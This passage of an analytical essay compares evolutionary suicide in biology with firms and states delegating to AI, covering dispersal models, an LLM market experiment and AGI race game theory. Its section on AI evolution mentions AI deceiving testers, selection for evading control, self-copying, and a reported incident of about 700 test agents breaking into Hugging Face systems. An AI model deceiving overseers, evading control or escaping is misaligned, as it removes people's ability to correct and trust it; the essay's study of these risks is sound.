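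In some of their simulations, the population repeatedly fell to a negligible fraction of its normal size and recovered, but they never saw evolutionary suicide. They conjecture that dormancy makes it impossible in their model, though their main theorem leaves out the cases in which such a crash occurs. The assumptions in these simulations also favour survival, because dormant cells never die and every type that would fail on its own can become dormant. A reserve that slowly dies, or one that the harmful type lacks, might give less protection.

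### When selection removes the migrants

Selection among populations depends on migrants to refill empty places, but selection can also change the tendency to migrate. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2002), in *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, modelled a species that lives in a very large number of identical patches. Some individuals leave their patch, and a proportion of them die on the way. Occasionally a catastrophe kills everyone in a patch but leaves it habitable.

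An individual that moves from one full patch to another gains nothing and risks its life. Without catastrophes, selection therefore reduces migration to zero. Catastrophes empty some patches, which can make leaving worthwhile because the first arrivals there have room to multiply.

In one version of the model, small local populations suffer catastrophes more often than large ones. If 5% of migrants die on the way, migration evolves to a rate that keeps the species alive. If 12% die, selection favours less migration at every rate at which the species can survive. Migration then declines until too few newcomers arrive to build up the small populations, and the species dies out.

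In another version, catastrophes strike all patches equally often, but each local population has an Allee effect. The growth rate per head that Gyllenberg and colleagues use in their example is

18*x*/(1 + *x*) − 1 − 8*x*,

where *x* is the size of the local population. It is zero at the full size of *x* = 1 and also at *x* = 1/8, below which a population shrinks unless newcomers arrive. To lift an emptied patch over that threshold, migrants have to arrive at a rate of roughly 3% of a full population per unit of time.

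Extinction can then result from too few catastrophes. When catastrophes are rare, nearly every patch is full, so selection favours individuals that stay where they are. Migration falls below the rate needed to refill emptied patches. Each patch still suffers a catastrophe eventually, so the patches empty one after another until the species is extinct.

This species has many populations and each catastrophe is local, yet it dies out because migration mostly benefits patches elsewhere. Before relying on survivors to repopulate empty places, we need to check that selection will preserve the behaviour that brings them there.

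### One population with no replacement

In a single well-mixed population, selection among populations cannot help because no other population is left to refill the habitat after a collapse. It also could not help in a worldwide competition among firms or states, because there is no second human civilisation to take over. Competitors meet at random, so on average they are no more closely related than any two members of the population, and *r* is zero. Selfish types also always have restrained neighbours to exploit. *The evolution of imperfect prudence* describes the result for pathogens, whose prudent strains are unstable in a well-mixed population because strains that exploit their hosts more voraciously outcompete them.

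Such a population can survive only if some force within it stops the trait before the boundary. Suppose a population of fighting animals dies out once fighting takes more than 40% of their energy, and the personal cost is *c* = 1. If *a* is 0.5, fighting levels off at 33% and the population survives. If *a* is 0.8, fighting would level off at 44%, so the population dies out before reaching that level. Among many populations with different values of *a*, those with lower values would survive and could spread. With one population, a tester has to measure *a*, *c* and where the boundary is before the population reaches it.

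## Whether firms and states form a population under selection

To measure such quantities among firms or states, researchers first have to decide what unit to count. In the biological models this was easy, because the unit was an animal, which has a body size and passes it on to its young. But if a bank lets AI software approve loans without a human check, the unit could be the bank, the practice of approving loans this way, or the software, and each of these spreads and disappears in a different way.

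In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, the variation must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call these conditions minimal because a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in animals. One of their borderline cases is growth without clear reproduction, as when one empire expands faster than others.

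Evolutionary suicide does not require births. Invasion fitness is a growth rate, and the equations are the same whether a type grows by reproducing, getting larger or converting others. But the theory requires the advantage to accumulate, so those who have the trait must mostly keep it or pass it on until the next small step occurs.

### What counts as reproduction for a firm

Economists have long described markets as evolutionary. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a market can select among firms even when their managers don't know why they are succeeding, because the firms that happen to make a profit stay in business and the others close. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of economic change in which the role of genes is played by a firm's routines, meaning its established ways of doing things, such as deciding who signs off a loan. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*,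 keeps this analogy but points out that knowledge also passes sideways between organisations, and that routines operate within rules people have designed.

A routine can become more common because the firms that use it grow, because new firms start out with it, or because existing firms copy it. Copying can be much the fastest. Suppose that a share *p* of an industry's output comes from firms that delegate. These firms grow at a rate *g*_D and the others at *g*_H. Suppose also that each firm looks at a rival *m* times a year, picks large rivals more often, and starts to delegate if the rival does. Then

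d*p*/d*t* = *p*·(1 − *p*)·(*g*_D − *g*_H + *m*).

If delegation adds 5 percentage points to a firm's annual growth and no firm copies another, delegating firms take 92 years to go from 1% of output to half. If each firm also looks at a rival once every two years and starts delegating if the rival does, they take about eight years, and no firm needs to close.

The spread of a practice is therefore weak evidence that it helps. With *m* at 0.5, delegation would take over even if it lowered growth by 10 percentage points a year, because the firms in this example copy without checking results. Real managers do check results, but they may see a rival's lower costs long before they see its mistakes.

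Testing whether selection favours delegation requires comparing firms that delegate with similar firms that don't. A simple comparison would mislead if the firms that adopt AI first were already growing faster. Adopting AI also isn't the same as delegating, since a firm whose staff check every output has adopted AI without giving up control.

Across the economy, AI has not yet had much effect on which firms survive. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reports no big effects on employment or market structure, though startups have become leaner and organisations flatter. This fits firms imitating one another and changing internally better than it fits a wave of bankruptcies among firms that keep people in charge.

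### An experiment with AI agents in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small market that meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Its twenty AI agents ran the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer to an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, with an altered copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

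One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word fragment). In a control condition without money, the researchers removed and replaced agents at random. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
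| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant. In the other two conditions, the agents adapted to a payment rule that nobody had told them about. They received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan for the market. The adaptation came from selection among them, as Alchian would have expected.

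The fall in accuracy is the result most relevant to delegation. The token market did not penalise accuracy itself, but agents that wrote more were both more accurate and more expensive, so selection for low cost also reduced accuracy. Human checks on AI could disappear in the same way if they cost money and customers cannot see them, even if no firm decided that checks were a bad idea. This is an extrapolation, since the agents had no human overseers.

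The experiment could not have produced evolutionary suicide, because each agent's balance depended only on its own answers and so no type could worsen conditions for the others. The researchers also created inheritance themselves by copying successful prompts, whereas in a real market someone has to choose to copy.

### Replacement and change inside firms

An industry's average level of delegation can rise because firms that delegate more take business from the others, or because firms change their own practice. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory that Harré applies to firms, separates these two effects. Suppose two firms each have half of a market, and one delegates 20% of its decisions and the other 60%. The average, weighted by market share, is 40%. A year later, the firm that delegates 60% has 60% of the market, and its rival now delegates 40%. The average is now 52%.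 The shift in market share alone would have added 4 points, so the other 8 came from the rival delegating more.

Imas and colleagues show how differently the two kinds of change can unfold. Their example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are weak at both tasks but help others work together. A firm's output per member depends on its members' skills and on how well they coordinate. A copy of the AI costs as much as the lowest wage a person will accept.

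In one case the AI coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators, and its skill at coding and writing rises from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm then replaces its specialists little by little, from 4.58 of them to none once the AI's skill reaches about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

In the other case, the AI's skill at both tasks stays at 4 while its coordination improves. People work in separate firms, where teams of coders and writers produce 13.8 units per member. At a coordination score of 0.80, the model's formula gives an all-AI firm 12.2 units per copy, too little to compete. Near 0.85, the AI firm matches the human teams' output per member. Every human-only firm then disappears at once, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero.

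This resembles the discontinuous transitions in the biological models, but it isn't evolutionary suicide, because the improvement in AI comes from outside the model, nothing in the model passes from one firm to another, and the economy goes on producing after the jump. In the model, a sudden replacement can still follow a long period with few bankruptcies. The two routes also differ in how easily people could go back, since a mixed firm can reverse its last small step but a closed firm would have to start again.

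Delegation does not always outcompete human work in this model. When AI only matches the average person working alone, teams of complementary specialists outperform it, so all fourteen people stay employed, but at lower wages.

### States adopt more often than they disappear

Some forms of political organisation have displaced others. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had a competitive advantage over the alternatives, and that their more rational economic arrangements were associated with a greater capacity to wage war. But states today rarely cease to exist, and competition changes them mainly through what they adopt. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated among them, because leaders feared attack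 or coercion by rivals.

Competition may also change states internally. In "Anarchy as Architect" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, and that a technology that looks beneficial may leave people worse off if it makes unequal forms of state more competitive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which warns that people may gradually lose influence as societies come to rely on AI, quotes their view that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

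If they are right, a practice can help a state outcompete others while harming the people inside it. Evolutionary suicide depends on this gap between relative success and welfare, but the gap alone is only a component tragedy, in which everyone is worse off but the competitors survive. A further argument would have to show that states cannot last once they have all adopted the practice.

The comparison is also weakened by the small number of states. There are about two hundred, and only a few can build the most advanced AI. Invasion fitness describes a mutant so rare that it leaves the residents' conditions unchanged. A great power that hands military decisions to AI is not rare in that sense, because its rivals notice and respond before selection can act. Great powers may be better described as a few players in a game, watching one another, than as a population, and the same goes for the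 few leading AI companies.

### Whether AI systems themselves evolve

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems. In his account, companies and militaries that let AI take over human roles gain a competitive advantage over those that hold back. He also argued that the most successful AI systems will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

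Boudry and Friederich reply mainly to the claim about selfish systems. In their account, Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because there are many of them, they will differ in fitness, and some of their features will survive and spread through copying. He also expects that the forces that make animals cooperate, such as kinship and returned favours, will not restrain AI that is far more capable than people.

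Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the three conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Engineers often change AI systems in large, planned steps, while mutations are mostly small and undirected. Companies also borrow one another's improvements, which mixes the lines of descent that selection acts on. Most importantly, people decide which systems to copy, and they may well choose docile and obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI with domestic animals. They agree that AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral", meaning it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

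Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in an April 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people control which systems reproduce, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. But they doubt that breeding AI is safe. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Animal breeders selected for traits that did not make the animals harder to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping. Any imperfect control also selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

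Boudry restates his position in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, writing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that deceiving someone does not help a deployed language model spread, so the deception serves none of the model's own interests. Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that language models lack the drive for self-preservation that natural selection gave organisms.

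Boudry's point about deception is convincing for a single conversation but less so over several generations of models, because developers build on the models that do well in tests and with customers. If a model does well by misleading its testers, its successors may inherit the tendency. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) raise the related problem that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. But no dog breeder's mistake could have had consequences on the scale that Müller and colleagues fear.

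They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. For such systems to evolve, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive outside human control. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. This was a serious failure of control, but it would be a case of selection only if the agents that escaped left more copies than the others. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds to determine when an AI deployment has become able to evolve.

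For now, breeding is the better description of how AI systems multiply, and Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But the breeders are competing firms. A developer that prefers a more controllable system may not be able to afford to build one if customers buy a rival's more capable system.

### When machines favour machines

Because firms want profits, the market might weed out AI that serves its own spread. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea in a model economy where machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software determines how the machine divides its output between the two, and the machines it builds run the same software.

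Suppose *n* machines share a fixed supply of electricity and together produce 4*n*/(1 + *n*) units of output, and each machine wears out after one period and costs one unit to replace.

| Machines | Total output | Used for replacements | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one machine, which builds one replacement and one unit of consumer goods. A machine that builds 1.05 machines instead will multiply, and so will its copies. If nobody restrains them, they increase until there are three, each with just enough electricity to replace itself.

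Prices can prevent this if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. Machines that overproduce machines then sell for less, so firms use fewer of them and those machines die out. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of performance, Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is unstable, however accurate the signal is. The only stable outcome is for machines to build only machines.

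A slight distortion gives a machine only a slight advantage, but it is also very hard to detect, and the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage. Suppose a machine with a distortion of size *ε* gains *ε* per generation and loses 20*ε*² through lower prices. A distortion of 0.1 gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so it disappears, while one of 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.002, so it spreads. Similarly, a population of soil microbes that resists outright cheats may still lose cooperation in small steps.

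Better monitoring still slows the spread of distortions. The fastest-spreading distortion takes about 370 generations to go from 1% of machines to half with a penalty of 20*ε*², and about 37,000 with a penalty of 2,000*ε*². We therefore can't infer much about the next decade from what is stable in the long run unless we know how accurate monitoring is and how quickly the machines reproduce. The model also assumes that machines pass their software on to the machines they build, and Boudry would object that people still control that step.

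### The unit that the comparison needs

The comparison with evolutionary suicide works best if the trait is delegation to AI and its carriers are firms and states. The resident is the usual level of delegation among competitors, and the mutant is a competitor that delegates slightly more. Invasion fitness is the rate at which the mutant's way of working gains output or military power through growth, new entrants or imitation. The viability boundary, if there is one, is the level of delegation beyond which nobody can prevent a shared catastrophe.

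Counting only the births and deaths of firms would miss most of the change, since a firm can go from no delegation to full delegation without closing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing AI lineages, but counting AI systems instead of firms would change the question. In evolutionary suicide the carriers of the trait die out, whereas in Ely and Szentes's worst outcome the machines persist and people get nothing.

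Delegation can spread even if AI is not selfish, because a firm that uses a perfectly obedient system to do people's work may still displace one that doesn't. But whether there is a boundary at all depends on the character of the AI systems. If they were reliable and stayed obedient, an economy that had delegated everything might carry on indefinitely. So if Boudry and Friederich are right, delegation can still spread, but it is less likely to end in ruin.

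Competitors already differ in how much they delegate, which gives selection the variation it requires. Inheritance is less faithful than in animals, because a firm that copies a rival may take the software but keep its own reviewers, and managers can drop a practice they regret. Inheritance would become more faithful if delegation went far enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers corporations run by AI systems and predicts that selection will act on them as it does on ordinary firms. In such a corporation, the practice and the software would succeed or fail with the firm, and there might be no manager left to return to the old way of working.

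## Who gains and who bears the loss when competitors delegate to AI

A bank that lets software approve loans without a human check keeps whatever it saves on staff. If the software's mistakes damage only that bank, it also bears the loss. Delegation resembles evolutionary suicide only if the bank keeps the gain while the loss falls as heavily on its rivals as on itself, as the thinning of the population does in the body-size model.

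Since 2025, economists and other researchers have published several models in which competing firms or states could cause a shared catastrophe with AI. Most concern the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Deploying such a system before anyone can reliably control it would be an extreme case of delegation. Three features of each model matter: whether the first mover gains, whether everyone shares the loss, and whether the loss means ruin or only decline.

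### A race in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who could each deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − *π* it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

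leader: *L* = (1 − *S*)·*π*·*V* − (1 − *π*)·*D* − *I*

follower: *F* = *S*·*π*·*V* − (1 − *π*)·*D*

A player prefers to deploy if leading is better than following. When we set *L* equal to *F*, the catastrophe term is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves (1 − 2*S*)·*π*·*V* = *I*. Solving for *V* gives the preemption threshold, the value of AGI above which it pays to get in before the rival:

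*V*_P = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)·*π*)

This formula holds if *S* is less than one half, and it does not contain *D*.

A second threshold is the value at which the leader expects to break even. Setting *L* to zero gives

*V*_S = (*I* + (1 − *π*)·*D*)/((1 − *S*)·*π*)

This threshold rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player whose AGI has a value in that range will deploy it despite expecting a loss.

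As an example, suppose that *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0.

| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold *V*_P | 20 | 20 |
| Break-even threshold *V*_S | 120 | 1,020 |
| Leader's expected payoff if *V* = 60 | −30 | −480 |
| Follower's expected payoff if *V* = 60 | −50 | −500 |

The leader is better off than the follower by 20 in both columns, so each player wants to deploy first. Multiplying the loss from the catastrophe by ten widens the suicide region and increases both players' expected losses, but doesn't make either player more cautious.

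If the follower gets a share of the prize, the suicide region exists only when *D* is greater than *I*·*S*/((1 − 2*S*)·(1 − *π*)). With a share of 25% and the other values unchanged, that limit is 10. (Tan prints a different condition, which depends on *V* and does not follow from the two thresholds.)

In this model the first mover gains, both players share the loss equally, and the loss can be total ruin. "Suicide" here means deploying at an expected loss. In the example, deployment still turns out well half the time, whereas a population beyond its viability boundary always dies out. The model assumes the probability and severity of catastrophe, so it cannot show whether delegation has such a boundary.

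Tan argues that a "warning shot", a disaster that falls short of ruin, would not stop the race. It might convince the players that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* does not affect the preemption threshold. It might even speed up the race if a player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, because that player has an extra reason to go first, which grows with *D*. Suppose each player puts its own chance of a safe AGI at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5. With *D* at 100, the preemption threshold falls to zero, so each would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep the other from going first. At least one of them must be wrong about whose AGI is safer.

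The players could also learn from an accident that AI is less reliable than they had believed. If their estimate of *π* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the preemption threshold would rise from 20 to 100, and neither would deploy an AGI worth 60. The argument about warning shots therefore holds when an accident changes their estimate of how large a catastrophe would be, but not when it changes their estimate of how likely one is.

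Tan accepts that a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require a developer to deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The follower doesn't pay this penalty, so it does not cancel out. A penalty of 2*D* would make the leader as cautious as someone who counted both players' losses, raising the threshold in the example from 20 to 220. No company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still raise the threshold. Guaranteeing the follower about 45% of the prize would also raise the threshold to 220.

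### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

The loss from a catastrophe, *D*, cancels out of each player's decision because the risk is the same whether that player or its rival deploys now. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back keeps the peace. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, so the threshold for striking first rises with *D*. The same would be true of AGI if holding back could leave both players unharmed.

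We can add that option to the example. Each player either deploys or holds back, and if both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With *V* at 60 and *D* at 100, a player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −50 |
| Player deploys | −30 | −40 |

Deploying is still the better choice against a rival who is certain to deploy. But a player should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will also hold back. With *D* at 1,000, a chance of just over 2% is enough. So a larger catastrophe makes restraint more attractive if the rival might hold back.

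The players could hold back now and still deploy AGI later. Tan assumes that *π* rises with the time spent on safety research. If both players waited until *π* reached 0.9, the leader's expected payoff would be 34 and the follower's −10, for an average of 12, compared with −40 if they deploy now.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries facing this kind of choice. Each develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

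Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 20.

| A country's expected payoff if | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| it alone accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| only its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. When *c* is 30, neither country wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint is stable. In general, mutual restraint is stable if *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)·(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from accelerating alone.

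Mutual racing is stable too, however large *c* is. A country whose rival is accelerating bears *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* cancels out, just as *D* does in Tan's model. Racing is therefore the best response to a racing rival in both models, but they differ in whether they assume the rival will race.

Tan replies that the RAND model describes decisions before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. This is only a partial answer, since competitors can slow down mid-race if each can see the other doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed may be helping to cause that behaviour.

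In a longer version of the RAND model, AGI has only some chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose two careful countries earn more from ordinary AI than two accelerating ones, and each would respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently. Abraham and colleagues show that restraint can then last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. This threat is a weaker deterrent if AGI is likely to arrive soon, because there may be little time left to carry it out.

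### When a leader can make everyone safer

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. Unlike either of Tan's players, a firm with a lead can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, because its rival is not yet advanced enough to cause a catastrophe.

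Let a firm's top speed be 1 and the speed of safety research be *g*. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest version, the rate of catastrophe is a constant *λ* whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. There are three cases:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)·(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and lasting restraint is not stable.
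- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)·*α*, both racing and restraint are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)·*α*, restraint is stable and endless racing is not.

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by 0.5, so both are better off racing when the rate of catastrophe is below 0.5. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of 1, so it slows down only when the rate of catastrophe is above 1.

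A greater danger can therefore stop a race, contrary to Tan's conclusion. But the low range is not safe, because the danger continues for as long as the firms race, which makes a catastrophe eventually certain. At a rate of 0.3, half of these races end in catastrophe within 2.3 units of time. The firms accept this because they value early profits more than later ones and would lose only their future profits in a catastrophe, though everyone else may lose far more. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took some account of society's losses.

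Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can develop a more capable model internally and build up a lead before its rival notices. For some values of *λ*, restraint survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough.

### Why the number of competitors matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

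An invented contest, much simpler than theirs, shows how this can happen. Each firm has the same budget, and its chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed. If it is first, the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe equals the proportion of its budget that it spent on speed. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. If each firm chooses the best split given what the others choose, the results are:

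| Number of firms | Spending on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm | Expected payoff for a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | −31 |

With two firms, spending 10% more on speed raises a firm's chance of being first by about 5%. With ten firms, it raises that chance by about 9%, because little of the extra speed is wasted on races the firm would have won anyway. In both cases, the firm's own AGI becomes 10% more likely to cause a catastrophe. More competitors therefore give each firm more reason to hurry but no more reason to be careful.

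The last column shows why firms stay in a race they expect to lose money on. If a firm drops out and the others carry on as before, it gives up its chance of the prize but still suffers from any catastrophe they cause. Dziuda said in an interview with the university where two of the researchers work that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. In markets with few firms, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AGI safer because developers can spend more on safety as well as speed.

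Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry could speed up the last stage of development, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs would complete this stage in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The racing figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison shows how much competition could matter if those assumptions are right.

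In this model, labs hurry because each wants the commercial prize for being first and bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize before dealing with the shared danger closes more than 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe, so the shared danger is much less of a problem when going first brings no advantage. Gan also considers labs that publish every discovery immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and research at any lab would advance them all. Each lab would therefore bear the full danger of its own research, and the labs would slow to the pace that suits them jointly.

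*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models players who each decide how loosely to restrict their technology, which for AI means how much the system may do independently. Of these models, this one comes closest to delegation in the sense used here. Looser restrictions help a player win, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. The danger can be greatest with two competitors, and additional ones make the players more careful.

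This happens because a player that goes further than everyone else adds the full extra risk however many rivals it has, but its chance of winning rises less when it has many. The increase from a small step is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* players, which is 0.25 for two and 0.09 for ten. In the invented contest, by contrast, a reckless firm endangers everyone only if it is first, which is less likely when there are many firms.

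The effect of the number of competitors on delegation therefore depends on how a catastrophe would come about. If a single firm's uncontrolled system could cause it, Polborn's model is the better guide. If it would take many firms delegating together, each firm's next step adds very little to the risk, and more competitors are likely to increase the danger. Even in Polborn's model, a new competitor could increase the danger if it cared unusually strongly about winning, because the possible level of restraint depends only on the competitor that values winning most. The model also implies that no competitor gains by being careful if all the others are completely reckless.

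### When the loss is a shrinking market

Competitors can also harm one another when their AI works as intended. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes firms that replace workers with cheaper AI. Those workers are also customers, so when they lose their jobs they spend less, and every firm in the industry loses sales.

Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI does the same job for 60, so a firm saves 40 by automating it. The worker replaces a quarter of the lost income, for example through another job or benefits, so their income falls by 75. If workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products, sales fall by 60. The firms have equal market shares, so they split this loss equally.

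| Number of firms | Saving to the firm that automates | Its own lost sales | Its net gain | Rivals' lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 | 6 | 34 | 54 |

The firms together lose 20 in every row. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it keeps the worker, but when there are two or more firms, each gains by automating, whatever the others do. If they all automate every job, each firm is worse off by 20 per job, and the workers lose most of their income.

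In general, a firm automates if the number of firms exceeds *ℓ*/*s*, where *ℓ* is the sales the industry loses per automated job and *s* is the firm's saving. If each further job is harder to automate than the last, firms automate only some jobs, but still more than the number that would maximise their combined profits. In an illustrative example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, where AI costs 30% of a worker's wage and the market has very many competitors, firms automate twice that number.

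More productive AI makes the problem worse. Each firm expects higher output to win it a larger share of the market, but if every firm raises its output, the shares don't change. A tax could correct the basic incentive to automate by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates a job. With four firms, the tax would be 45 per automated job, more than the 25 a firm would otherwise gain.

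The equations in *The AI Layoff Trap* describe a milder outcome than the "boundless productivity and zero demand" its introduction warns of, because some spending always comes from outside the industry's workforce. If this outside spending is 50 per job, full automation reduces sales from 130 to 70 and costs from 100 to 60, so profit falls from 30 to 10 and the industry survives. If outside spending is only 30, firms start to make losses and some close. Each survivor then gets a larger share of the outside spending, just as the trees left in a thinned stand get more light.

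This is decline, or what biologists call a component tragedy. Ruin would require something like an Allee effect, in which each closure made survival harder for the remaining firms, and the model has no such effect. Even the decline depends on what happens to the workers. If most of them moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting income losses.

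### What blind selection would do

The competitors in all these models work out the consequences of their choices. Blind selection, whether among animals or among firms that expand or copy one another, instead depends only on the difference between competitors' results, so a loss that two competitors bear equally does not affect which one is selected.

The consequences differ most where calculating competitors would hold back:

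| Example | Competitors that calculate | Selection on relative success |
|---|---|---|
| RAND model with *c* = 30 | Restraint is stable | The accelerating country gets 50 and its rival 10, so acceleration spreads |
| Invented contest between speed and safety | Two firms spend 20% on speed, and many firms spend up to a third | Spending on speed rises to 50%, even with two firms |
| Layoffs with three firms, a saving of 15 and lost sales of 60 | No firm automates | Automation spreads |

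In the layoff example, a firm that automates a job saves 15 and loses 20 in sales, so a manager who understood this would keep the worker. But each of its two rivals also loses 20 and saves nothing. The firm that automates ends up 5 worse off than before but 15 better off than its rivals. If the most successful firm expands or attracts imitators, automation spreads even though it harmed every firm, including the one that started it.

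Selection alone can therefore spread a practice through an industry, however large the shared loss, and can lead industries to automate beyond the point that would benefit them. Neither result requires firms to fear a rival or even to know that the loss exists.

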